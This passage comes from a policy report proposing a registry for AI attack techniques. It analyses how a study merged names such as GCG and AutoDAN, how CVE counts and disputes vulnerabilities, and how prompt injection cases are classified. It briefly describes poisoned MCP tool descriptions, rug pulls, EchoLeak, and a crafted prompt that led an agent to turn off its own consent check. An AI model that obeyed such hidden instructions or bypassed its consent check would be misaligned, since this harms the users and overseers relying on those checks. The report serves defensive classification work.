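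Correct placement is weak evidence that the merges were right. If the program had failed to merge "GCG" with "greedy coordinate gradient", it could have put both in the same leaf, and a reviewer would have marked both placements correct. If it had merged the two AutoDANs, a reviewer who saw only a description of Liu's method could have approved the placement without noticing Zhu's. The 92% is therefore compatible with many wrong merges and many missed ones.

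Iyer and colleagues merged names using more than 50 hand-made clusters of variants, along with rules for ambiguous abbreviations and for different techniques that share a name. They report checking the extraction, the placement and the claims of novelty, but not the merges. Their released code lets others inspect the rules, but measuring the merges' accuracy requires pairs of names that people have independently judged to be the same technique or different ones.

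The closest evidence comes from the novelty check, in which reviewers found 16 cases of "genuinely distinct methods sharing a group key", meaning that one group held different attacks. Another four claims were wrong because of naming collisions. Iyer and colleagues do not report whether they split the 16 groups. These cases don't give an error rate, because the check would find a wrong merge only if the group's novelty claims looked odd. It would have missed a wrong merge of two attacks that papers only cite.

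AutoDAN is the obvious test case because Liu's method and Zhu's share the name. Iyer and colleagues attribute all 11 forms of the name to Liu's method, cite only Liu's paper, and do not say how they handled mentions of Zhu's. Their rules for shared names may have separated the two. If not, some of the 259 papers are about Zhu's method. Reading the citations in a sample of those papers would settle this in an afternoon.

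GCG clearly has many names, but the count of 29 also depends on the merges. It is too high if the group includes modified versions of GCG that should count as separate attacks, and too low if the program missed some spellings.

### How many attacks are new

Iyer and colleagues report that the share of new attacks has settled at about 18%. They calculate this as a share of all mentions, most of which refer to earlier work. The 1,133 new groups equal 18% of the 6,366 mentions but 45% of the 2,521 groups.

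The choice of denominator also changes which areas look most inventive:

| Category | New | Mentions | Groups | New as share of mentions | New as share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 148 | 472 | 267 | 31% | 55% |
| Methods of generating attacks | 270 | 2,465 | 492 | 11% | 55% |
| Manipulating how a model generates text | 34 | 82 | 62 | 41% | 55% |
| Extracting private information | 40 | 101 | 84 | 40% | 48% |
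| Jailbreaking | 628 | 2,869 | 1,350 | 22% | 47% |
| Disrupting a service | 46 | 134 | 103 | 34% | 45% |

The new attacks in the table add up to 1,166, slightly more than the 1,133 new groups, so the last column is approximate. Iyer and colleagues infer from the 11% for methods of generating attacks that researchers in this category have moved from discovery to refinement. As a share of groups, the category is tied for highest, but its share of mentions is low because papers keep using GCG and AutoDAN for comparison. Service disruption has a fairly high share of mentions but the lowest share of groups.

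The share of mentions shows what researchers write about, but the number of groups matters more for planning a registry because each new attack needs an entry. Papers from 2026 contained 357 claims of a new attack by 10 April, when collection ended, or about 25 a week from this set of papers alone.

The group figures also contain errors. On review, Iyer and colleagues dropped 161 of the 2,521 groups because they were not attacks or were outside the study's scope, leaving 2,360. Missing papers lower the count of new attacks, because an attack whose original paper is not in the database appears only through citations and is counted as old. False claims of novelty raise the count, so the net error could be in either direction.

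### Catch-all categories and search methods

Sixty of the 507 leaves hold ten or more attacks each, and Iyer and colleagues call them catch-alls. The largest, for adversarial changes to images, holds 126. Six of the 60 have published sizes and the other 54 hold at least ten attacks each, so together they hold at least 901 of the 2,360 attacks, or 38%.

GCG shows why a leaf can't serve as an identifier. Its 29 names belong in one registry entry as aliases, but the GCG leaf holds 67 attacks, each of which would need its own entry if the merging was right. A registry that treated the whole leaf as GCG would hide the variants that researchers most need to tell apart. Iyer and colleagues suggest splitting the leaf by how each variant works. They add that splitting the largest catch-alls would not change their finding about gaps in benchmarks, because that finding depends on much broader categories.

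Catch-all categories still help narrow the search for duplicates, because two names for the same attack will often end up in the same leaf. But letting a program merge names within them is risky, because the groups are large and their members resemble each other.

Giving each attack several labels could also help with deduplication. In *SoK* (apparently a retitled version of *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 for a first sort of 272 papers, then reviewed them by hand and gave each method every label that applied. Conflicting labels are a reason not to merge two methods. For example, a label for the search method would separate the two attacks named AutoDAN.

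Separating search methods from the text they produce affects a lot of the data, because 39% of all mentions are of methods for generating attacks. Iyer and colleagues list GCG among those methods in their taxonomy, but for the benchmark comparison they classify it by its output, a suffix that gets past input filters. A registry could link a method's entry to its output's entry with the label "produces". If it recorded one as an alias of the other, a defence tested only on published suffixes could appear to have been tested against the search method.

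### Reviewing and testing the merges

Fixed rules can rule out some merges before a person looks at them. Pavani and colleagues added rules that no score could override, such as one that different phone numbers mean different restaurants. On their restaurant data, the rules raised purity, roughly the share of records grouped with the right restaurant, from 53% to 84%. For attacks, a registry could forbid merging a category with one of its members or a method with its output. If two names cite different original papers, the registry should send them to a reviewer rather than forbid the merge, because two teams may have discovered the same attack independently.

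Reviewers should start with large groups, groups that depend on a bare name, and any group that several papers claim to have introduced. Iyer and colleagues found most of the known wrong merges through that last check, which takes little effort. Reviewing all 2,360 groups is also feasible. At five minutes per group, one person would need about five weeks.

Measuring precision would take less time. Reviewers could draw one pair of differently named mentions from each of 200 groups and judge whether both refer to the same attack. Taking one pair per group would stop GCG from dominating the result. If 92% of the pairs were correct, the true figure for such groups would probably lie between 87% and 95%.

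Recall is harder to measure, because almost any two mentions drawn from different groups will be different attacks, so checking random pairs would reveal few missed duplicates. A better test could use synonyms that authors have stated themselves, including abbreviations in brackets, old and new names from retitled papers, and remarks such as Trail of Bits' note that others call line jumping "tool poisoning". Recall would then be the share of these pairs that the registry's program had grouped together. This estimate would probably be too high, since stated synonyms are easier to find than those nobody has noticed.

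## One identifier or several: the counting rules of CVE

Reviewers can't judge whether a merge was right until they agree on how different two attacks must be to count as separate. Researchers have no agreed rule for attack techniques, but the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has detailed rules for counting vulnerabilities.

### What a CVE identifier names

Steve Christey Coley and David Mann started CVE in 1999. Vulnerabilities had no common names at the time, so comparing the output of different companies' security tools took a lot of work (CVE Program, 2024). An identifier such as CVE-2024-3303 lets readers tell when different advisories concern the same flaw.

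Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) has been in force since 25 August 2026. A CNA is an organisation the program authorises to assign identifiers. The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that attackers can exploit to cause harm. Every CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected. An attack technique isn't tied to any particular product, so it can't have a CVE identifier.

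### The tests for sameness

Many of the counting rules depend on whether two flaws are independently fixable, meaning a developer could fix one without fixing the other.

| Rule | Situation | Identifiers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.11 | The flaws are independently fixable | One for each flaw | Recommended |
| 4.2.12 | The CNA is uncertain whether they are | One | Recommended |
| 4.2.13 | Several products share the vulnerable code | One | Mandatory |
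| 4.2.13 | They don't share it, or the CNA is uncertain | Different ones | Recommended |
| 4.2.14 | Products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or specification, and a secure way to use it exists | One for each known vulnerable implementation | Mandatory |
| 4.2.14 | No secure way exists | One | Mandatory |
| 4.2.14 | The CNA is uncertain whether one exists | One for each known vulnerable implementation | Recommended |
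| 4.2.15 | The flaws are fully interdependent | One | Mandatory |

The CVE Program's example of interdependence is an integer overflow that causes a buffer overflow. A program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large to store and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, the two count as one vulnerability.

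The Claude Code flaw that Trail of Bits documented is probably independent. Even if the client filtered out the control codes that hid a malicious tool description, it could still pass a visible one to the model.

A CNA assigns one identifier by default when it is unsure whether two flaws can be fixed independently, but several when it is unsure whether products share code. The rules contain no explanation for the difference, but it makes practical sense. Two flaws that may share a fix probably need only one developer to act, so a single identifier does little harm. When several products are affected, each developer may have to act, and a customer who finds no identifier for a product may assume the product is safe.

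CNAs seem to find the rules tolerable. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), participants in an October 2025 workshop ranked the rules last among the seven most significant problems facing CVE and data quality first.

### Five products and one protocol

Suppose that five agents, A to E, connect to tools through MCP, and that a server can mislead all of them with hidden instructions in a tool's description. Suppose also that the CNAs responsible agree that this is a vulnerability. The number of identifiers then depends on where the flaw is:

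| Facts | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| All five agents include the same client library, and its code contains the flaw | 1 |
| Each developer wrote a separate client, and a secure way to use MCP exists | 5 |
| Each developer wrote a separate client, and MCP leaves no secure way to use it | 1 |
| Each developer wrote a separate client, and the CNA can't tell whether a secure way exists | 5 |
| A, B and C share a flawed library, D and E have their own clients, and a secure way exists | 3 |

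Products that share a library may still need separate identifiers. If the library could check descriptions but the developers of A, B and C had each turned the check off, each product would need its own identifier, because there was a secure way to use the library.

Whether a secure way to use MCP exists is debatable. A client could ignore the server's descriptions and use ones written by its own developers. That would stop the attack but remove much of the benefit of a protocol that lets agents discover new tools. A CNA would assign five identifiers if it accepted this as a secure way to use MCP, but only one if it thought this defeated the protocol's purpose.

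The attack technique is the same in every row. Someone who counted techniques by CVE identifier could therefore report one, three or five, depending on how the developers wrote their software. A registry should give the technique one identifier and link it to all of its CVE identifiers.

### Merging, splitting and rejecting

CNAs can change the number of CVE identifiers after publication. Rule 4.5.3.6 lets them reject a published record, for example because no vulnerability exists or because another CNA has already assigned the flaw an identifier. Rule 4.5.3.7 requires them to explain the rejection.

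Rule 4.5.3.8 lets CNAs merge identifiers and requires them to reject the ones that become redundant. They should choose which to keep by considering factors such as when each identifier was published and how widely people know and use it. The rule sets no thresholds and no order of priority among these factors. If two CNAs published identifiers for the same flaw three days apart, and security scanners and news reports adopted the later one, the CNAs could keep it. In zoology, by contrast, a younger name can displace an older one under the ordinary rules only with evidence from at least ten years of use.

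A registry of techniques could use CVE's looser approach for its identifiers, since the identifiers have no meaning in themselves and bring little credit. It should also require the record of a rejected identifier to name its replacement. The CNA rules require the record to explain the rejection but don't expressly require it to name a replacement.

Under rule 4.5.3.9, CNAs may split an identifier and issue new ones as needed, but the rule doesn't specify which flaw keeps the old number. A registry could decide in advance that the old identifier stays with the technique that contains the reference example.

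Duplicates are likely to become more common. Participants in a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) reported that AI tools had sharply increased the number of vulnerability reports, including duplicates. Some organisations find a flaw themselves and receive an outside report of it months later. Under the rules, CNAs should ask anyone requesting an identifier whether they have already requested one from another CNA. A registry could put the same question on its submission form.

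Changes to the counting rules don't apply to identifiers that CNAs have already assigned, so totals from different years may reflect different rules. Rule numbers also change, so a citation of a rule should include the version. In version 4.2.0, rule 4.2.9 refers CNAs to guidance in rule 4.1.15, which doesn't exist in that version. The guidance is now in 4.1.14.

### What gets no CVE identifier

Rule 4.1.6 advises CNAs not to treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or a developer's implementation of it has a specific flaw. The CVE Program clarified this rule in the August 2026 version.

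Suppose an attacker rewords a hostile email until a prompt injection filter lets it through. The filter has missed one of countless possible wordings, so the bypass would normally get no identifier. If the filter instead skipped every attachment because of a programming error, the developer could correct the error, so it could get an identifier.

Several other exclusions affect attacks on agents:

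- General-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, so the Deadbugz server would not qualify. A legitimate product that somebody has modified to become malicious may.
- CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes many research prototypes.
- CNAs must not number flaws that somebody put into a product deliberately for teaching or research.

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA can't base a decision solely on the type of technology, so it can't refuse an identifier just because the product uses AI. It can refuse one because the attack only gets past an imperfect filter, since it would give the same answer about a spam filter. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue.

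These exclusions suit a list of product flaws, but they would leave large gaps in a registry of techniques. GCG, Crescendo and both methods called AutoDAN get past a model's safety training, and none is a flaw in a particular product. A registry should therefore not require a CVE identifier as evidence that an attack matters.

### Prompt injection and the AI playbook

Some prompt injection flaws fall on each side of this line. The CVE AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, has been writing a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for December report that one Board member urged the program to define the limits soon, because outside organisations might otherwise do so.

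The group's early view was that prompt injections generally don't qualify if they only bypass detection, but can if they lead to a classic security problem, such as exposing personal data. This account is second-hand but agrees with rule 4.1.6. It comes from *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post by Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that by 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. It covered prompt injection and also model deserialization bugs, which can let code hidden in a model file run when software loads the file. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities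 from weaknesses and exploits. The August 2026 rules don't list the playbook among the documents that CNAs may need to consult, so it probably had no official force by then.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for assigning CVEs to applications. When an attacker uses SQL injection to extract data, the database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on an unsafe query. NVIDIA argues that a model misled by a hostile prompt also works as designed, and that the flaw is in the application that failed to control access or detect the attack. In its view, a CVE for the model would only record that all models are open to such attacks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can find and replace the specific weights that were altered.

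The argument about usefulness is persuasive, because an identifier that applied to every language model would not help anyone decide what to update. NVIDIA also describes CVE as a list of fixable weaknesses, but rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a fix is not enough to exclude models. Board members and others who reviewed examples at a 2024 workshop found no reason to exclude flaws in language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for April.

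### One technique, several vulnerabilities

An application can have a fixable flaw even if its model remains open to prompt injection. CVE-2026-78379, for example, affects Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents. One tool runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. According to the record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through another one, called batch, with a setting that turned off the consent request. An attacker might then run any Python code on the agent's host computer.

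| Kind of entry | In this case |
|---|---|
| Attack technique | Using a prompt to make an agent turn off its own consent check through another tool |
| Weakness | CWE-1427, the failure to separate outside text from the developer's instructions |
| Vulnerability | CVE-2026-78379, in versions before 0.8.5 |

Amazon's fix is version 0.8.5. The technique may still work against another company's agent, which would then need its own CVE identifier. The registry would keep one entry for the technique and add the new identifier to it.

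GitLab, a platform for storing and developing software, had a different flaw with the same underlying weakness. The record for CVE-2024-3303, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. The CVE Program published the record in February 2025, but the identifier contains 2024 because a CNA may use the year in which it reserved the identifier. The year in a CVE identifier therefore does not reliably show who described an attack first.

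Some vulnerabilities also have names that sound like techniques. EchoLeak is the popular name for CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract a user's data without the user clicking anything. A registry should list EchoLeak as an example of indirect prompt injection, not as an alias for it. Otherwise, readers could take a report that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak to mean that the whole technique no longer worked.

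### A test for techniques

CVE's test of independent fixability extends naturally to techniques. Two attacks are distinct if a defence that fully stops one leaves the other working. Iyer and colleagues used a related idea when they compared benchmarks by which defences the attacks get past.

The test works well for attacks that reach an agent through different channels. Suppose a client replaces every tool description from a server with one written by the client's developers. No hostile description can reach the model, but a tool can still return a document that contains hostile instructions. A client that passed on descriptions but withheld all tool results from the model would stop the second attack and not the first. The two attacks are therefore distinct, and ATLAS also gives them separate entries.

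The test also helps with the Deadbugz server, which has no single obvious place in ATLAS. If a client keeps the descriptions it received when it first connected, a later malicious change has no effect, but a description that was hostile from the start still works. A perfect review at the first connection would stop the hostile description but not the later change. The delayed change should therefore have its own entry, which could use Invariant Labs' name, "rug pull".

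Sometimes a defence can stop one technique without stopping another, but not the reverse. Preventing one server's descriptions from affecting another server's tools would stop shadowing but leave other hostile descriptions working. Any defence that stopped all hostile descriptions would also stop shadowing. This suggests that shadowing is a variant of tool poisoning, and the registry should record it as one.

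The defence used in the test has to target how the attack works, not its consequences. Blocking all outgoing data would stop a poisoned description that steals a key but not one that deletes files. Counting that block as a defence would make these two techniques, although the attacker has only changed the goal.

The test fails for search methods such as GCG. If GCG and another procedure produce the same suffix, a prompt filter receives identical text and must treat both attacks alike. The test would therefore merge the two procedures, even though they may differ in speed, compute and required model access. A registry should compare the procedures themselves and use the test only for their outputs.

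It is also hard to apply to jailbreaks, because defences rarely stop them completely. Suppose a filter reduces one jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 2% and another's from 80% to 50%. The filter affects them differently but stops neither completely, and rewording the first might restore much of its success. Any cutoff for counting a jailbreak as stopped would be arbitrary, and whether a jailbreak met it could change with the model or the attacker's effort.

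When the test gives no clear answer, a registry of attack techniques should issue separate identifiers, whereas CVE rule 4.2.12 defaults to one. Extra CVE identifiers can make companies track one repair twice, but a technique registry can easily link its extra identifiers later. Splitting an entry is harder, because someone has to reread every report that cited it to find out which attack the report described.

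Each decision should record the defence that separated the two attacks, the evidence that it stopped one of them, and the date. If nobody knows of a defence that separates them, the registry should record that without declaring the names synonyms, since someone may develop such a defence later.

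## Who issues identifiers and who settles disputes

People have to apply any test for telling techniques apart, and they will sometimes disagree. CVE divides the equivalent work for software flaws among nearly 500 numbering authorities (CNAs), according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Many are software companies and open-source projects that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products.

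### Roles in the CVE Program

Each CNA has a scope, a published statement of which flaws it may assign identifiers to. A supplier's scope usually covers its own products, while a research group's scope usually covers flaws it discovers in products that no other CNA covers.

| Role | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| CNA | Assigns identifiers and publishes records within its scope |
| CNA of last resort | Assigns identifiers when no other CNA covers the product or the responsible one doesn't act |
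| Root | Oversees a group of CNAs, approves their scopes and hears disputes |
| Top-Level Root | Oversees Roots and hears appeals against their decisions |
| Council of Roots | Handles disagreements that cross hierarchies, and some final appeals |
| Secretariat | Gives scopes their final approval and runs the program day to day |
| Board | Approves the rules, grants exceptions and can remove a CNA |

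MITRE is at once the Secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort. Under MITRE's guidance, a supplier who objects to a published record may file a dispute with MITRE's Top-Level Root. If MITRE also issued the record, it hears a complaint about its own decision. A registry of attack techniques should therefore send appeals to people outside the organisation that issues its identifiers.

### A contested request, step by step

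Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and wants an identifier for it. Under the August 2026 rules from the CVE Program, the request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher asks the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, which has the right of first refusal.
2. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.
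3. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA says that no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to open a dispute. If the CNA accepts that there is a vulnerability but won't number it, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort instead.
4. Once a CNA has made an identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. After that, its Root can have a CNA of last resort publish it.

The time limits have caused confusion. According to the CVE Program's minutes for January 2026, the 72 hours for assignment should begin only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. The August rules still start the 72 hours when the Root learns of the refusal. A registry that sets deadlines should state which event starts each one.

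A policy from the CVE Program (2022) gave the CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it, with extensions. A party who disagreed with the decision could go to the Root, then the Top-Level Root, and finally the Council of Roots if it chose to step in. Minutes of the CVE Board (2024) show that the Board had never formally approved the policy and that the Council was not yet an official body, so the policy's standing was doubtful. The Board approved a revised policy on 2 July 2025, according to a newsletter reposted by patchcontrol (2025).

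If the dispute process doesn't resolve a disagreement, a published record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and program members who display the record must show both. The CVE Program's October 2025 minutes describe a debate about permanently disputed records. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to present both views and let users decide. The second approach suits disagreements about whether two attack techniques are the same, because the identifiers remain usable whether or not they are.

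### Two disputes and three years of counts

The developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their own software. daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* describes a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate when a web address began with a dot. The developers fixed it in December 2025 but refused to give it an identifier, because such addresses are illegal in the internet's ordinary naming system and an attack would need a series of unlikely conditions. Every curl CVE also creates work for security teams around the world, since the software has about thirty billion installations.

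The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for the developers' reasons again on 28 May and 15 June and received much the same answer each time. On 24 June, 134 days after first contacting curl, MITRE agreed with curl and called the decision final.

The January 2026 minutes describe a case with the opposite outcome. A supplier did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but another CNA disputed this on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Participants complained that coordinating disputes by email was inefficient and made cases hard to track. A shared case file would help, and might have saved the curl project from having to explain itself three times.

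Tod Beardsley, the Board member who wrote runZero's post, counted how often such conflicts affect records. The categories below don't overlap:

| Year in the identifier | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication, with no dispute | Rejected after a dispute | Still disputed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 69 | 17 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 108 | 82 | 105 |
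| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 85 | 18 | 120 |

Beardsley concludes that disputes are rare and that most disputed records survive. That holds for 2023 and 2025, but 44% of the disputed 2024 records were rejected. The counts also omit cases like curl's, in which the CNA refuses to assign an identifier, so no record exists. A registry should publish its refusals so that others can tell whether it treats applicants fairly.

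### Where scopes stop duplicates and where they don't

If only one CNA covers a product, two CNAs should not number the same flaw. Scopes still overlap, often because two research groups find a flaw at the same time or several suppliers use the same vulnerable library. The CNAs should then agree on who assigns the identifier. If they can't, the lowest-level body above all of them decides. If the wrong CNA has already published a record, a Root can transfer ownership of the record without changing its number.

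A single flaw can still receive two identifiers. CVE-2025-55182 identified a flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. Next.js, a framework built on React, published its own notice, *CVE-2025-66478*, under a second identifier to track the flaw's effect on Next.js applications. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66478* (2025) records that GitHub reserved the second identifier on 2 December 2025 and rejected it as a duplicate about 25 hours later.

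The rejected record has a "replacedBy" field containing the React identifier, so software can redirect readers automatically. But when Next.js updated its notice on 6 December, it kept the rejected number in the title. Even a quick correction won't reach every page that used the old number, so a registry has to keep redirects permanently.

Scopes can also leave gaps. HeroDevs, a company and CNA, told the Board about flaws in a fork, a separately maintained copy of abandoned software. According to the CVE Program's minutes, attackers were exploiting the flaws, but the flaws did not appear in CVE records because the relevant CNA did not recognise forks.

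### The funding scare of April 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays MITRE to run CVE. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would lapse the next day. The website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have stopped adding new CVEs, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million and gives 16 March 2026 as the new end date.

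The scare gave new weight to three alternatives:

- **The CVE Foundation.** Longtime Board members launched this non-profit on 16 April 2025 to secure the program's independence, according to GovTech. CVE Foundation's *Ensuring the Longevity of the CVE Program* (2025) argues that no single nation should own or control CVE, because people make and use software across borders.
- **GCVE.** This system, started by the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL, lets each numbering authority issue identifiers without central approval. It includes existing CVE numbers, so CVE-2025-66478 is also GCVE-0-2025-66478. The CVE Program's Board decided in July 2025 to contact GCVE about working together.
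- **The EU database.** The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. An EU directive of 2022 had already required one, so the scare made it more relevant but did not cause it.

CISA answered that it should keep leading the program, arguing that private organisations face conflicts of interest and put shareholders first. The concern about shareholders doesn't apply to the CVE Foundation, a non-profit, although non-profits can still depend on corporate donors. The Record reported that the Foundation described its goals as compatible with CISA's, and that several Board members privately questioned the government's commitment. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reported that CISA was also considering more diverse funding.

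CVE is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that, according to sources, CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The Board heard on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to the copy of the article at longform.social (2026). Two weeks earlier, a Board member had again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the Secretariat had again said it could not provide it, so the Board, which approves CVE's rules, could not check the funding terms itself.

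In June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a plan to put CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability program into law through the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could limit the program's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

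### More reports, including invented ones

CNAs had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by 18 September, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). A forecast at the time put the year's total at 96,000. First-quarter submissions to the US government's vulnerability database were a third higher than a year earlier.

More than 700 people registered for the July 2026 forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, which the organisers planned as a listening and working session rather than a策 policy-making one. Participants supported more work on data standards and processes, but the CVE Program's summary reports no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes. Jerry Gamblin, one of the speakers, argued that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list is not in itself a crisis. Daniel Larson of CISA described the strain on CNAs of last resort. AI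 tools find flaws in abandoned projects with no obvious CNA, and these CNAs have to decide on them with incomplete information.

On the day of the forum, the software security company JFrog published *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an analysis of 55 vulnerability advisories from one GitHub account. JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated, probably with a language model, and that the other described a real bug. It checked the code cited in six advisories about the database software SQLite and ran the supposed attacks, none of which worked. One advisory cited line 3,555 of a file with only 2,706 lines, and another described a fix that nobody had made.

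Three of the six had critical severity ratings, and the software company Red Hat initially gave one the maximum score of 10. News reports overstated how far the batch had spread. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) treats all 55 as CVEs that reached the US government's database. According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), only some already had published CVE records, and MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch on the day JFrog's analysis came out.

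MITRE promises in its guidance to accept a discoverer's request only if the claim is unique and valid. But Berger found no real identity check on the public form and no requirement that anyone reproduce the bug. A poster on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE demanded far more proof to remove a record than to create one. The CVE Program acknowledges that CVE is "attestation based", meaning it relies largely on what CNAs and reporters assert. Board participants have discussed a separate label for whether anyone has validated a record, so that "disputed" would not also have to cover unvalidated records.

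From the start, a technique registry should label each entry "unconfirmed" until someone unconnected with the discoverer has reproduced the attack or examined independent evidence of it. Reviewers can rerun the reference example, but a language model can invent a convincing log as easily as it can invent an advisory.

### What has changed since the summer

NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies CVE records and adds details such as severity scores. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST published 30 questions about modernising the database on 12 August 2026 and asked for answers by 13 October. More automation could add those details faster, but it would not stop invented records unless somebody also checked the underlying claims.

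CISA's quality framework, published on 22 September, covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include how quickly the program makes decisions and how often CNAs have to correct published records, but Mascellino notes that CISA set no targets or deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical, partly because CISA had not released figures for the program's current performance, which are needed to measure any improvement. In November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) described the same framework.

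The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets frontier AI companies act as research CNAs for an initial six months, followed by a formal review. Companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check for duplicates. They may not assign an identifier to a flaw if the supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, they must tell it that it can choose another CNA, and they can assign an identifier themselves only if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours.

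These terms are stricter than those of the public form, through which the SQLite reports were accepted, and they keep suppliers in control of flaws in their own products. They don't settle what happens when two AI companies find the same flaw in the same week. The CVE Program's Board confirmed in August that the pilot operates within the existing rules, and asked a small group to review scope, duplicates and credit.

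### Who could number attack techniques

CVE can give suppliers the first chance to assign an identifier because flaws are found in products, which usually have a supplier. An attack technique has no supplier, so someone else would need to get the first chance.

| Possible issuer | Advantage | Conflict or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The discoverer | Knows the attack and has the logs | Gains credit by presenting a variant as a new technique |
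| A neutral editor | Has no attack or product to promote | Needs a salary and can become a bottleneck |
| A research body, such as a university laboratory | Can rerun attacks and compare them | Publishes attacks of its own and often depends on temporary grants |

AI companies could also issue identifiers, and they have the best records of attacks on their own products. But a company may prefer to classify a new attack as a variant of one it has already fixed.

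Letting several organizations issue identifiers would probably reproduce the confusion that a registry is meant to end. If Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits had both been numbering authorities, the tool-description attack could easily have received two identifiers. Dividing techniques by product would not help, because one technique works against many products. If techniques were divided by channel, such as tool descriptions or web pages, an attack that used several channels would have several possible issuers. Each group could number its own discoveries, as research CNAs do, but research CNAs are one of the places where CVE's scopes still overlap.

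The main argument for federation is volume, and it is much weaker for techniques than for software vulnerabilities. CNAs published about 257 CVEs a day in 2026 up to mid-September. The papers Iyer and colleagues collected contained about 25 claims of a new attack a week. One editor, spending an hour on each, could handle them in a working week and have some time left for attacks that appear only in blog posts. If AI systems begin to find techniques as fast as they now find software flaws, the registry could train more editors and give them a shared queue before considering independent issuers.

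With central issuing, one editor's mistakes or blind spots would affect the whole registry, and a backlog would delay everyone. The best arrangement is to let discoverers reserve an identifier before publication, write the first description and choose the name, while the editor decides whether the technique needs its own entry. Unused reservations do little harm. In 2025, CNAs cancelled 1,545 CVE numbers before publication, which Beardsley describes as mostly routine housekeeping.

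If the editor hasn't decided within ten working days of receiving a complete submission, the registry should publish the entry as provisional. Appeals could go to three researchers from different organisations who haven't worked on the attack or sold a defence against it. They should publish their reasons, including any dissent.

### Adoption and funding

Using the registry should be voluntary. CVE is voluntary, and no organisation could force every researcher, company and blogger to request a number. Zoologists' resistance to compulsory registration also supports a voluntary system. The officials' warning about rigid rules for CVE applies even more strongly to a field whose basic terms are still changing.

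If adoption is voluntary, some discoverers will not apply for identifiers, particularly companies that want to promote their own names for attacks. The editor can number many of these attacks once they are published. Conferences and benchmark builders could ask authors for identifiers after the registry has shown that it answers quickly and makes few mistakes.

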